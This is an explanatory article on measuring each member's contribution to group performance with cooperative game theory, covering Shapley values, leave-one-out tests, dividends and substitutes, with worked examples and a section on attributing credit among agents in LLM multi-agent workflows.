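# Measuring a Member's Contribution to Group Performance with Cooperative Games

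## Members, coalitions and the value function

A cooperative game consists of the members of a group and a number for every subset of them, which measures how well that subset does by itself. Mathematicians and economists devised these games to study how partners might divide a joint gain. Researchers also use them to measure how much each member matters to a result the whole group produces. The members may be people on a team, species in an ecosystem, genes in a cell or variables in a statistical model. In each case, the method is based on comparing how the group does with and without the member.

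A group's total result is not enough to measure each member's contribution. Suppose three people produce an article together and readers give it 90 points out of 100. Each person may have added 30 points that they would have added to any team. One person may have done all the work while the other two did nothing. Or the article may have needed all three, and would have scored zero if any one of them had been missing. These cases differ only in what the score would have been with someone missing, which can't be inferred from the total of 90.

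Economists met the same difficulty in the theory of the firm. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that when a team produces something jointly, finding each worker's marginal product (the output that the worker's input adds) may cost so much that employers measure effort instead. In response, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* (2002) distinguished two obstacles. It may be hard in practice to find out what each worker adds, and where workers have synergy, so that their joint output is not a sum of separate parts, an individual marginal product may be impossible to find even in principle. Synergy rules out only a single fixed number per worker. The difference a worker makes to a particular set of colleagues is still well defined, and a cooperative game contains all of those differences.

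### The definitions

A *member* is one contributor to the group, called a "player" in game theory. N is the full group, and n is the number of members in it. A *coalition* is any subset of N. Some works, including Airiau's *Cooperative games and multiagent systems* (2013), use the term only for nonempty subsets, but it is convenient to include the empty set because a member working alone can then be treated as joining an empty coalition.

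The *value function*, v, gives every coalition S a number v(S) for its performance. Game theorists also call it the characteristic function. In the standard version that Airiau sets out, a coalition's value depends only on who is in it. If two members of a three-person team work as a pair, for example, their score is the same whatever the third member does.

For any member i, a *context* is the set of other members present when i joins. The *marginal contribution* of i to a context S is the value with i added, minus the value without:

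v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

A member's marginal contribution can be negative. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* gives the example of three adventurers who fight a dragon for its gold. In one variant, two of them would win 1,100 coins as a pair but only 1,000 with the third, so the third adventurer's marginal contribution to that pair is −100.

One context has a name of its own in most applied work. The *leave-one-out contribution* of a member is the marginal contribution when everyone else is present:

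v(N) − v(N without i)

A member's marginal contribution to the full group is a popular measure because anyone who can observe the group with and without that member can calculate it. A full value function requires much more information, because a group of n members has 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. Each member has 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts, which are the coalitions of other members they could join, and makes one marginal contribution in each. A group of three has eight coalitions and four contexts per member. In a group of twenty, each member has 524,288 contexts.

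### Three people and eight numbers

Let A and B be two writers who cover mostly the same material, and let C be an editor. The value of a coalition is the score readers would give its article. We write v(AB) as short for v({A, B}), the value of the coalition of A and B.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| nobody | 0 |
| A | 40 |
| B | 40 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 80 |
| B and C | 80 |
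| A, B and C | 90 |

How much does A matter? There are four contexts that A could join, and so four subtractions to make.

| Context | Value without A | Value with A | A's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| B and C | 80 | 90 | 10 |

A adds 40 points working alone, 10 when joining B, 70 when joining C, and 10 when joining B and C together. These are equally valid measures of A's contribution, each to a different coalition. C, an editor, gains 70 points from A when there is no other writer, but only 10 when B is already in the group.

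The same problem affects comparisons between members. A and B score 40 each alone and C scores 10, so ranking members by their solo scores puts C last. Ranking them by leave-one-out contribution puts C first. The full group scores 90, which falls to 80 without A, 80 without B and 50 without C, so the contributions are 10, 10 and 40. Both rankings use the same table of values, but each considers only one context per member, either working alone or joining both of the others. They ignore the contexts in between, such as A joining only C, where A adds 70.

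A value function is *additive* if every coalition's value is the sum of fixed individual amounts, so that each member adds the same amount in every context. The value function in this example is not additive, even though the solo scores of 40, 40 and 10 add up to 90, the score of the full team. If it were, A and B would score 80 together instead of 50, and A and C would score 50 instead of 80. The shortfall and the surplus happen to cancel in the full team, so testing the members only one at a time and then all together could wrongly suggest that the function is additive. Airiau calls a value function "unconstrained" when joining forces helps some coalitions and hurts others, and considers this the hardest and most interesting case.

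### From dividing gains to measuring importance

The value function came out of the study of conflict. John von Neumann published a theory of parlour games in 1928, and he and Morgenstern extended it to economic life in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). For simplicity, they assumed that everyone in the economy wants money, which people can divide and transfer freely. This assumption helps justify describing each coalition by a single number, because if partners can pass money among themselves, it is enough to know how much they have in total.

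When outsiders can also act, what a coalition earns depends partly on what they do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defined a coalition's worth as the most it can secure when everyone else tries to hold its winnings down, as Carpente, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2003) explain in *Values for strategic games in which players cooperate*. Suppose a coalition has two possible plans and the outsiders have two possible replies. The first plan earns the coalition 2 against one reply and 0 against the other, while the second earns 1 and 2 respectively. If the coalition must commit to a single plan, it can guarantee itself 1 by choosing the second. If it can choose at random, using the first plan a third of the time and the second two thirds, it averages 4/3 whatever the outsiders do, which is its worth under von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition. Carpente and colleagues propose an alternative definition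 for situations where randomising is not plausible, which gives the same coalition a worth of 1.

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, adopted the idea of a guaranteed amount. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), v(S) is what a coalition can "assuredly win", regardless of what the other players do. Shapley cautioned that if carrying out their worst threats would badly hurt the outsiders themselves, the resulting numbers are too low to reflect what the coalition would really get. Measurements of a member's contribution usually drop the assumption of hostile outsiders. When C is away, C is not trying to ruin the article, so v(AB) = 50 is just the score that A and B get without an editor.

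Shapley had already made measurement attractive in 1953 by introducing what became known as the Shapley value. It condenses a whole value function into one number per member, the average of the member's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the group could assemble. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an evaluation of a player's prospects before play begins. In 1967 Shapley described the number both as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth" to a randomly formed coalition and as a "fair division" of a crop between a landowner and the peasants who work the land. The calculation is the same under both descriptions, but only the first is needed for measuring importance.

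*Cooperative Games* opens with adventurers who have 1,000 gold coins to share out. A later exercise replaces the adventurers with three predictors from a linear regression, and the gold with R², the proportion of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. The value of a set of predictors is the R² of a model that contains only those predictors. The aim is to learn which predictor has the most explanatory power, rather than to divide a payment.

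The reversal among A, B and C also occurs in the exercise's synthetic data. Alone, the first predictor reaches an R² of 0.122 and the second 0.097, so the first looks slightly better. All three predictors together reach 0.623. Removing the first lowers this to 0.620, while removing the second lowers it to 0.581. Their leave-one-out contributions are therefore 0.003 and 0.042, which makes the second look much better. The third predictor ranks highest on both measures, with an R² of 0.551 alone and a leave-one-out contribution of 0.449. A ranking can therefore depend on which other predictors are in the model, and only the values of the coalitions can show whether it does.

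### Adding, deserving and picking

What a member adds to a group, what the member deserves, and whom to pick for the team are three separate questions. People easily confuse them because the mathematics began as a theory of how to divide a payoff.

A member's contribution to a coalition is the coalition's value with that member minus its value without them. Each such difference measures a change in group performance, and it may vary between coalitions, so a member's contribution may be a list of numbers rather than a single one.

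Deciding what each member deserves requires a rule of division, and the value function cannot justify that rule. Shapley's farming example shows why. A landowner does no work, the peasants own no land, and the size of the crop depends on how many peasants work the field. Suppose one peasant can grow a crop worth 60 and two can grow a crop worth 80. Without the landowner there is no field, so the landowner's leave-one-out contribution is the entire 80. Each peasant's is 20, because losing one peasant reduces the crop from 80 to 60. The three contributions add up to 120, but there is only 80 to share. A competitive labour market, as Shapley describes it, would pay each peasant the 20 that a worker adds at full production and leave the landowner with 40. Shapley's own averaging gives each peasant a little under 17 and the landowner a little under 47. Both divisions use the same value function,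 v, which cannot settle whether a person should earn 40 or 47 for owning a field because it does not record how the landowner acquired the field or how tired the peasants are.

Airiau divides coalition formation into choosing the members and sharing out what they produce, and notes that when members are self-interested the two must be settled together, because a rational agent will turn down a coalition if another offers more. Predictors and genes can't refuse to join, so they can be chosen by performance alone. Even then, a ranking of individuals may be a poor guide to the best group. If the article can have only one author, the best choice is A or B, who each score 40 alone. If it can have two, A and B make the worst pair, with a score of 50, while either of them would score 80 with C, who scores only 10 alone.

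## What counts as performance, and what counts as absence

Before filling in a table of values like the one for A, B and C, an analyst has to decide what to measure and what it means for a member to be missing. The analyst may also have to decide how people outside a coalition behave and whether the order of joining matters. A contribution score is calculated by subtracting one entry in the table from another, so it depends on all of these decisions, and two analysts who watch the same team and calculate correctly can report different contributions.

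### The measure

Suppose a magazine prints any article that scores at least 75 points and rejects the rest, and the owner only cares whether the article is printed. A coalition's value is now 1 if its article is printed and 0 if it is rejected. The coalitions with value 1 are A and C, B and C, and all three together. Each member alone has value 0, and so do A and B together, because their article scores only 50 points.

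On this measure, A makes a difference in only one of four contexts, when C is present and B is not. The article fails when A works alone or with only B, and it passes with B and C whether or not A joins them. C also adds nothing alone, but turns a failure into a pass when joining A, B or both. The 40 points that A scores alone and the 10 that A adds to B no longer count, because the article still fails in both cases.

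De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, note that rewards in cooperative games often work this way, with a group receiving nothing until it meets a quota. The level of the quota matters as much as its existence:

| Pass mark | Coalitions that pass | When A makes the difference | When C makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | any with a writer | working alone, or joining C | never |
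| 45 | any two people, or all three | joining B or C, but not both | joining A or B, but not both |
| 75 | C with at least one writer | joining C only | joining A, B or both |
| 85 | all three | joining B and C together | joining A and B together |

C adds nothing when the pass mark is 30 but is indispensable when it is 75, even though nobody's work has changed. At pass marks of 45 and 85, the three people are interchangeable.

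Applying a pass mark changes the scale of performance drastically, but milder changes of scale can also alter how much a member's contribution depends on who else is in the group. This matters for the next section, on why contributions vary at all. The measure also includes the rule for combining the members' work, so a crowd that answers test questions by majority vote has a different value function than it would under another voting rule.

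### An empty place, a stand-in or a reorganised team

The original table treats an absent member's place as empty, so nobody edits the article when C is away. This is a sensible way to work out what the team would lose if C fell ill tomorrow, but it is less sensible for a team that would hire another editor.

Sports analysts often use the second comparison. In baseball, "value over replacement" compares a player with the kind of substitute a club could sign cheaply, who is usually worse than the league average. The choice of substitute affects the result, because an exactly average player adds nothing compared with an average substitute but adds something compared with a cheap one.

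Suppose that freelancers are available to the magazine. The article scores 82 if a freelance writer replaces either A or B, and 85 if a freelance editor replaces C. The full team scores 90, so A and B now add 8 points each and C adds 5. When an absent member's place stayed empty, C's leave-one-out contribution was 40, the highest of the three. It is now the lowest, because the article still needs an editor as much as before but that editor doesn't have to be C. The empty coalition now stands for a team of three freelancers. If that team would score 60, only 30 points are left to attribute to A, B and C.

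A team may also respond to a loss by working differently. Béal, Casajus and colleagues (2019), in *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games*, study groups that can split into smaller teams when that produces more. In one example, three owners of a transport network earn 6 as a single group. If the first works alone and the other two work together, the first earns 3 and the pair earns 4, for a total of 7. They therefore consider the *superadditive cover*, a value function in which each coalition is worth the highest total it can reach by dividing itself up in any way or by staying whole.

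In the writing example, A and B are worth 50 together but 80 if each writes a separate article. All three are worth 90 together, but 120 if A works alone and B works with C. With one member gone, the remaining two can always reach 80. Everyone's leave-one-out contribution is then 40:

| What happens to the missing member's place | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays empty | 10 | 10 | 40 |
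| A freelancer fills it | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| The group divides itself in the best way, with or without the member | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The last row depends on adding up the scores of separate articles. That works for profits, but it is doubtful for readers' ratings, since two mediocre articles don't amount to one excellent article. If only the group's best article counted, allowing the group to split up would change nothing here. So the choice of what absence means depends on the choice of measure.

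Teams can also reorganise without splitting. B might learn to edit after C leaves. C's measured contribution would then be large in the first month and small a year later, and both figures could be accurate.

### Removing an input from a predictive model

The same problem arises when researchers explain the output of a statistical model. The members are the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and credit score, and the aim is to measure how much each one contributed to a prediction. But a trained model usually needs a number for every input, so an analyst can't leave one out. De Marchi and colleagues list four ways around this. The analyst can put in a constant, draw a value from a probability distribution, use a second model to guess the missing value, or retrain the original model without that input.

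Researchers have long disagreed about two ways of averaging over the missing values. *Conditional* removal averages the model's predictions over the people in the data who share the known inputs of the person in question. *Marginal* removal averages the predictions over everyone in the data, after setting those inputs to that person's values. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains that the two methods can differ only when the inputs are correlated.

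In a small example of the kind Rozenfeld analyses, a bank's model multiplies an applicant's credit score by 10 and ignores income. Both inputs are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so people with an income of 1 have an average credit score of 0.8. The applicant has a value of 1 for both.

| Known inputs | Value with conditional removal | Value with marginal removal |
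|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| income | 8 | 0 |
| credit score | 10 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |

Under conditional removal, income adds 8 when nothing else is known and 0 when the credit score is known. Averaging the two gives income a Shapley value of 4 and leaves the credit score with 6. Under marginal removal, income gets 0 and the credit score gets the full 10. The conditional method credits income, which the model never uses, because learning someone's income changes what one should expect the model to predict.

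A different fault of marginal removal is that it can pair values that never occur together. Rozenfeld gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone too young to have one. The training data contains no such people, so the model's predictions about them may be meaningless, but those predictions are still included in the average.

Rozenfeld prefers the marginal method because conditional removal, in Rozenfeld's view, makes a mistake of principle by treating a correlation between inputs as if one caused the other. Rozenfeld considers the marginal method's impossible inputs a practical problem that analysts can often reduce. This argument is strong if the aim is to find out how the model uses its inputs, but weaker if the aim is to find out what we can learn from a person's income about their likely result. Rozenfeld mentions other researchers' proposal to use marginal removal for explaining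 the model and conditional removal for exploring the data.

Neither method shows whether the bank needed the credit score. Income may determine who repays, and the model may rely on credit scores only because they go along with income. De Marchi and colleagues argue that methods which keep the trained model and alter its inputs can't detect this. If a model uses an input, scrambling that input will make its predictions worse, even when another model could have done equally well without it. They recommend retraining without the input, which is like letting a team reorganise after losing a member. The regression exercise described earlier also did this, by fitting a separate model to each set of predictors. The drawback is the amount of training required, since twenty inputs give over a million models.

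### What the outsiders do

People left out of a coalition may compete with it, help it or hinder it, whereas an input left out of a model does nothing. The value function therefore has to assume which of these the people left out will do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's worst-case rule counts only what a coalition can guarantee itself. This made sense for the zero-sum games they mainly studied, where one side's gain is always the other side's loss, so outsiders who look after their own interests are bound to hold down the coalition's payoff. Most situations are not zero-sum. According to *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024), von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested covering these by adding a fictitious player whose gains and losses would bring the total to zero.

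The worst-case rule is convenient in that two separate coalitions can always guarantee at least as much after merging as they could in total apart, as *A substitute for the classical Neumann--Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (2019) points out. The table for A and B, who score 40 each alone and 50 together, therefore cannot have come from a worst-case calculation. The paper also mentions a standing objection that the rule lacks an economic justification.

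Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, show how misleading the assumption can be. Three people share a production facility. The first unit costs nothing to make, the second costs 1, the third costs 2, and so on. Person 1 values a first unit at 6 and a second at 3. Person 2 values a first unit at 12 and a second at 6. Person 3 values a first unit at 12, a second at 8 and a third at 4. If all three cooperate, they can gain at most 34 after costs.

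If person 1 wants only to harm persons 2 and 3, those two can gain nothing on their own. Person 1 can order 12 units, so that the next one costs 12 and is no longer worth buying. But person 1 would then pay 66 for goods that he or she values at 9. Atay and Trudeau reject such threats as not credible and assume instead that outsiders do what is best for themselves. Person 1 then orders two units. Persons 2 and 3 can gain 24 if person 1 orders first, and 32 if they order first.

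Subtracting figures like these from 34 gives each person's leave-one-out contribution:

| Behaviour of the person outside | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does as much harm as possible | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Orders first, out of self-interest | 10 | 17 | 22 |
| Orders last, out of self-interest | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Under the worst-case rule, the three people appear equally essential, because any one of them could ruin the other two. The other two rules both rank person 3 first and person 1 last, but give different amounts. The bottom row would be the same if the outsider stayed away altogether, because a coalition that orders first faces the same prices either way.

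Going last can be better than going first. In another version of the example, Atay and Trudeau let later units cost less than earlier ones. Person 1, acting alone, then gains nothing by ordering first but gains 7 by ordering last, after the others have paid for the expensive units.

### When the outsiders form groups of their own

Outsiders can also form coalitions with one another. A company may care a great deal whether two of its competitors merge. A coalition then doesn't have a single value, because its performance depends on how the outsiders have grouped themselves.

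Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, extended the theory to cover this by replacing the value function with a *partition function*, which takes a complete division of the members into groups and gives a value to each group in it. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) follows standard usage in saying that externalities are positive when a merger between outsiders helps a coalition and negative when it hurts the coalition.

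This adds many numbers. Three people can form seven nonempty coalitions, but there are ten ways to pair a coalition with a division of the group that contains it. For ten people, there are 1,023 coalitions and 562,595 such pairs.

It also makes a member's marginal contribution ambiguous. As *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) explains, the loss to a coalition when a member leaves depends on where that member goes. Suppose A, B and C publish articles that compete for the same readers. While C works alone, A and B score 50 together. If A leaves and also works alone, B scores 40. If A leaves to join C, B faces a stronger rival and scores only 25. A's marginal contribution to the coalition with B is therefore either 10 or 25, depending on which move we assume.

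Game theorists have proposed several ways to settle on one number. *Steady Marginality* (2011) describes two extremes. One calculates B's value as if no outsiders had merged, which gives A a contribution of 10, and the other as if all of them had, which gives 25. An analyst can also take a weighted average between these extremes. In *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, each coalition assigns a probability to every way the outsiders might divide up. If there is a one in three chance that A would join C, B can expect a score of 35 without A, so A's contribution is 15. The weights matter a lot here, and an analyst can't get them from data on how the existing groups perform, because they are a forecast of what people would do.

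### When order matters

So far we have treated a coalition as a set of members, ignoring the order in which they join. But that order can affect how much a member contributes. An editor can improve a finished draft, but has little to do if they arrive before the writer has produced one.

In *The Shapley Value for n-Person Games in Generalized Characteristic Function Form*, Nowak and Radzik (1994) studied value functions that give a separate number to each ordering of a coalition's members. In *Implementation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games*, Michalak and Rahwan (2014) describe practical cases where order matters. In one, contestants had to find and photograph five "suspects" in different cities within 12 hours, using referrals through social networks. The search goes faster if people with many contacts join early. In another, several universities share the cost of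 a visiting expert, which depends on the expert's route.

Suppose that A and C score 80 if A writes first and C edits afterwards, but only 50 if C goes first, and that C scores 10 alone. How much A adds to C depends on where A is placed in the order. Nowak and Radzik place the newcomer last, so the pair scores 50 and A adds 40. Michalak and Rahwan contrast this with a later proposal by Sánchez and Bergantiños, who average the score over all the positions the newcomer could take. The pair's average score is 65, so A adds 55.

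The two rules also give different comparisons of A and C. When C joins A, Nowak and Radzik's rule gives C 80 − 40 = 40, the same as A. The averaging rule gives C 65 − 40 = 25, less than half of A's figure. Nowak and Radzik's rule, which places the newcomer last, suits a process in which people arrive one after another and can't go back to an earlier stage. Averaging makes more sense if a manager hasn't yet decided the order. Either way, the number of values to measure grows quickly with group size. Ten members form 1,024 coalitions, but 9,864,101 ordered ones.

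### Language-model workflows and the single-trace method

When several AI agents work in sequence, their order makes it hard to test how the group would perform without one of them. Each agent is a large language model with its own instructions, and the agents pass text along until the last one gives an answer. If a researcher removes one agent and reruns the workflow, every later agent receives different text and may respond differently. The rerun is also expensive, and its result can vary by chance.

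In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose calculating contributions from a single run. Their method, SLIC, needs a rubric that divides the final score into weighted yes-or-no items. For every item that the answer satisfies, a separate language model reads the record of the run and traces the relevant idea back to its sources. It labels each idea as new, carried over from earlier text, or derived from earlier ideas, and notes which agent was responsible. SLIC uses these links to find the smallest sets of agents whose work was enough to support the item. A coalition earns the item's weight if it contains at least one of those sets. The result is an ordinary value function, from which SLIC computes Shapley values.

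In one of the paper's examples, four agents handle a medical case. The first picks out the patient's signs and symptoms. The second uses them to diagnose the patient and recommend a lower dose. The third reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original record, and the fourth writes the prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either the third agent or the first two together can support it. The prescription is worth 20 points and requires the first, second and fourth agents. The Shapley values are 8.33 each for the first two agents and 6.67 each for the other two. The third agent's leave-one-out contribution would be zero, because the first two could reach the diagnosis without it.

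The method assumes that someone can separate the ideas in a text and trace each one to its source. Jiang and colleagues prove that its scores equal the ordinary Shapley values if it is also true that the value depends only on which agents take part, the record shows everything relevant, and no agent's text masks another's or depends on the order of work.

Their first experiment was designed to meet these conditions. Three agents worked independently on separate parts of 50 medical questions, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. Scoring all seven nonempty coalitions took an average of 95.9 language model calls per question, while SLIC took 13.7, or 85.7% fewer. That reduction simply reflects doing one scoring run instead of seven, so the accuracy results are more informative. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, SLIC's rankings had a correlation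 of 0.814 with those from the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out scores. Asking a language model to estimate each agent's share directly took as few calls as SLIC, but the correlation was only 0.479.

These figures have limitations. The researchers dropped rubric items on which their automated judge gave different verdicts across three runs. In a sample of 15 questions, 22% of items had a split verdict for at least one coalition, so the comparison favours items that are easy to score. With four agents, the saving rose to 93.3%, but the correlation fell to 0.665. Most importantly, the agents in this experiment did not interact. The experiment shows that SLIC can approximate the Shapley value with less computation when order is irrelevant, but it does not test SLIC in the situation that makes reruns unreliable.

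A score from a single run still measures, in a narrow sense, what would have happened without an agent. Jiang and colleagues took 160 of the links that their method had found in other workflows, deleted the supporting ideas from the text that the next agent received, and ran that agent again with everything else fixed. The idea they supported appeared about 96% of the time with the original text and 2% after the deletion. Rewording the text without removing the ideas made no difference. By their criteria, the test confirmed 149 of the 160 links. It could not reveal links that the method had missed, and it tested only one step at a time.

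Removing an agent from the whole workflow can have a different effect, because the other agents may make up for the loss or go wrong in new ways. A second experiment compared SLIC's scores with the damage from removing each agent and rerunning everything, in four kinds of task. The rank correlations averaged 0.81, but each one compares only five agents, and one of the five merely passed text along, so it was almost certain to come last on both measures. The amounts differed widely in the medical task, where the agent that recommended the next step received 22% of the total credit from SLIC but accounted for 78% of the damage in the reruns.

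Both figures can be right, because SLIC estimates whose ideas supported the answer the workflow actually gave, while a rerun shows how the remaining agents perform. The difference matters most for agents near the end of a workflow. In one test, an agent that only merged and formatted the others' work had a very low score, yet tampering with that agent caused a large drop in performance. Although the score fairly reflects how few ideas the agent added, it is a poor guide to which agent needs the closest checking.

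## Why the same member adds different amounts in different company

Choosing what to measure and what absence means fixes the table of values, but a member's contribution can still depend on who else is present. In the original table for the article, where an absent person's place stays empty, A adds 40 points alone, 10 to B, 70 to C, and 10 to B and C together. Such differences appear exactly when the value function is not additive.

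### When everyone always adds the same amount

If the empty coalition is worth 0, each member adds the same amount to every coalition they join exactly when v is additive.

Suppose v is additive, so that each member i has a fixed amount aᵢ and a coalition's value is the sum of its members' amounts. Then i adds aᵢ to any context S, because the amounts of the people already in S stay the same when i joins.

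Suppose instead that each member i adds the same amount aᵢ to every coalition they join. If we build any coalition one member at a time, starting from the empty coalition, each new member i raises the value by aᵢ. The finished coalition is therefore worth the sum of its members' amounts, so the game is additive.

Game theorists call a member who adds the same amount to every coalition a "dummy player". *A Measure of Synergy in Coalitions* (Rahwan, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2014) uses "game of dummies" for an additive value function, in which each coalition's value is the sum of its members' fixed amounts. This condition is demanding because, in a group of twenty, the values of all 1,048,575 nonempty coalitions would have to be sums of just twenty fixed amounts.

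If one member's contribution depends on who else is in the group, at least one other member's must too. Suppose everyone except A is a dummy, so each of them adds a fixed amount to any coalition. A coalition with A is worth A's solo score plus the others' fixed amounts, and without A it is worth only those fixed amounts. A therefore always adds the solo score and is a dummy too.

### Complements and substitutes

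To find out where additivity fails, we can compare what i adds to a context S with what i adds when j is there as well. The change is the *second difference*:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

If it is positive, i and j are *complements* in that context, because each adds more when the other is present. If it is negative, they are *substitutes*, because each adds less. If it is zero, neither affects what the other adds.

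| Pair | Nobody else present | Third person present |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 − 40 − 40 + 0 = −30 | 90 − 80 − 80 + 10 = −60 |
| A and C | 80 − 40 − 10 + 0 = 30 | 90 − 50 − 80 + 40 = 0 |
| B and C | 80 − 40 − 10 + 0 = 30 | 90 − 50 − 80 + 40 = 0 |

The two writers are substitutes with or without the editor, but more strongly with the editor. A writer and the editor are complements when they work as a pair, but not when the other writer is there. Comparing a pair's joint score with their solo scores is therefore not enough. One also has to look at what happens when the two join other coalitions, as Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*.

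Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so the effect is always mutual. C raises A's contribution by 30 points, from 40 to 70, and A raises C's by the same amount, from 10 to 40. The value function shows that the extra 30 points appear when both are present, but not why. C may be a gifted editor, or A may write drafts that any editor could improve.

### Dividends

Second differences describe two members at a time, but some effects involve three or more. A coalition's *dividend*, or Harsanyi dividend (after the economist John Harsanyi), is the part of its value that the smaller coalitions inside it don't account for. An individual's dividend is their solo score, and a larger coalition's dividend is its value minus the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it, so the calculation starts with individuals and works upwards.

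| Coalition | Value | Total dividends of smaller coalitions | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 50 | 40 + 40 = 80 | −30 |
| A and C | 80 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 30 |
| B and C | 80 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 30 |
| A, B and C | 90 | 40 + 40 + 10 − 30 + 30 + 30 = 120 | −30 |

There is also a direct formula. The dividend d(S) is a sum over every coalition T inside S, including S itself, with alternating signs:

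d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For the full team, this gives 90 − 50 − 80 − 80 + 40 + 40 + 10 = −30, as before.

When A joins a context, the only dividends that A brings in are those of coalitions that contain A and otherwise only people already there. Adding them up reproduces all four of A's contributions:

| Context | Dividends that A brings in | A's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 40 | 40 |
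| B | 40 − 30 | 10 |
| C | 40 + 30 | 70 |
| B and C | 40 − 30 + 30 − 30 | 10 |

A adds 10 points to B alone and 10 to B and C together, but the two figures have different components. With B alone, A's contribution falls by 30 points because A covers the same material as B. With B and C, it falls by the same 30 points, rises by 30 because A gives C something to edit, and then falls by 30 again, which cancels that gain.

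The last loss comes from the full team's dividend, which is −30 because C's editing would otherwise be counted twice, not because the three get on badly. A and C have a dividend of 30 because C improves A's article, and B and C have a dividend of 30 because C improves B's. The full team produces only one article for C to improve, so the −30 cancels one of these dividends.

The three-person dividend is also the amount by which each person changes the interaction between the other two. When C joins, the second difference for A and B falls from −30 to −60, and when B joins, the one for A and C falls from 30 to 0, a change of −30 in both cases. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that if the dividend of three people is zero, any two of them may still interact strongly, even though no effect requires all three at once.

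A value function is additive exactly when every coalition of two or more members has a dividend of zero, because each member then adds only their own dividend. Dividends hold the same information as values, since summing the dividends inside a coalition gives back its value. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, by Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, gives formulas for converting in both directions. There are as many dividends as values, so using dividends shortens the description only if one can assume that the dividends of large coalitions are negligible, as models for groups with many unobserved coalitions often do.

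### Groups in which company always helps, or always hurts

In some groups, interactions never change sign. Shapley studied one such class in *Cores of Convex Games* (1971), in which the incentive to join a coalition increases as the coalition grows. Shapley called these games convex, and the usual mathematical term is *supermodular*. The condition is that, for any two coalitions S and T,

v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T)

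This is equivalent to requiring that no second difference is negative, so no two members are substitutes in any context. A safe that opens only with three keys is an example, because the first two keys add no value and the third adds all of it. If the inequality is reversed, the value function is *submodular*, and no two members are complements in any context. This is true of security cameras with overlapping views, if their value is the total area they cover. A new camera adds only the area that the others miss, which can shrink but not grow as more cameras are installed.

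Supermodularity and submodularity limit how misleading a leave-one-out contribution can be. In a supermodular game, a member's leave-one-out contribution is the largest they make to any coalition, and these contributions add up to at least the group's value, v(N). This is because, if members join one at a time, the amounts they add sum to v(N), and each member adds no more than they would by joining last. In a submodular game, a member's leave-one-out contribution is the smallest they make to any coalition, and the total is at most v(N).

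The article game is neither supermodular nor submodular, because with nobody else present, A and B are substitutes and A and C are complements. The leave-one-out contributions of 10, 10 and 40 still add up to 60, less than the team's 90, as they could in a submodular game. Comparing their sum with the team's total is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a group's members are all substitutes.

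A game is not necessarily supermodular just because coalitions never lose by merging. In Shapley's farming example, no merger reduces total output, but the first peasant to join the landowner adds 60 and the second adds only 20. The peasants are therefore substitutes when the landowner is in the coalition.

### Redundancy

Substitution causes the most trouble for leave-one-out tests when either of two members can do the whole job. With the pass mark of 30, a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Either writer, A or B, is enough to reach the mark, so removing only A, only B or only C leaves the result at 1.

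All three people have a leave-one-out contribution of zero, but for different reasons. C adds nothing on this measure, while A and B can each replace the other, and if both were missing there would be no article worth printing. The dividends distinguish these cases, since A and B have 1 each, the pair has −1, and every coalition containing C has 0.

Finding a backup requires removing it together with whatever it backs up. If any one of m members is enough, removing fewer than m of them has no effect. The number of combinations to test grows quickly, since a group of twenty has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three. Partial redundancy is also easy to underestimate. On the original scale, A and B each have a leave-one-out contribution of 10, but losing both would cut the score from 90 to 10, a drop four times the sum of their separate losses.

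Inputs to predictive models often overlap in this way. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) examined a model that predicts Boston house prices from 13 features of a property and its neighbourhood. Most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes. For example, when two features each pushed the predicted price down, their interaction tended to push it back up. The researchers suspect this happens because the features are correlated, so the second of two related facts about a house adds less.

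### Could a different scale remove the problem?

One might object that context dependence is an artefact of the units. A field yields 10 sacks of grain if left alone, 20 with fertiliser, 30 with irrigation and 60 with both. Fertiliser adds 10 sacks to a dry field and 30 to an irrigated one, so the two treatments look like complements. But fertiliser doubles the yield with or without irrigation. If we measure the logarithm of the yield, fertiliser adds log 2 in both cases, so the interaction disappears even though nothing about the field has changed.

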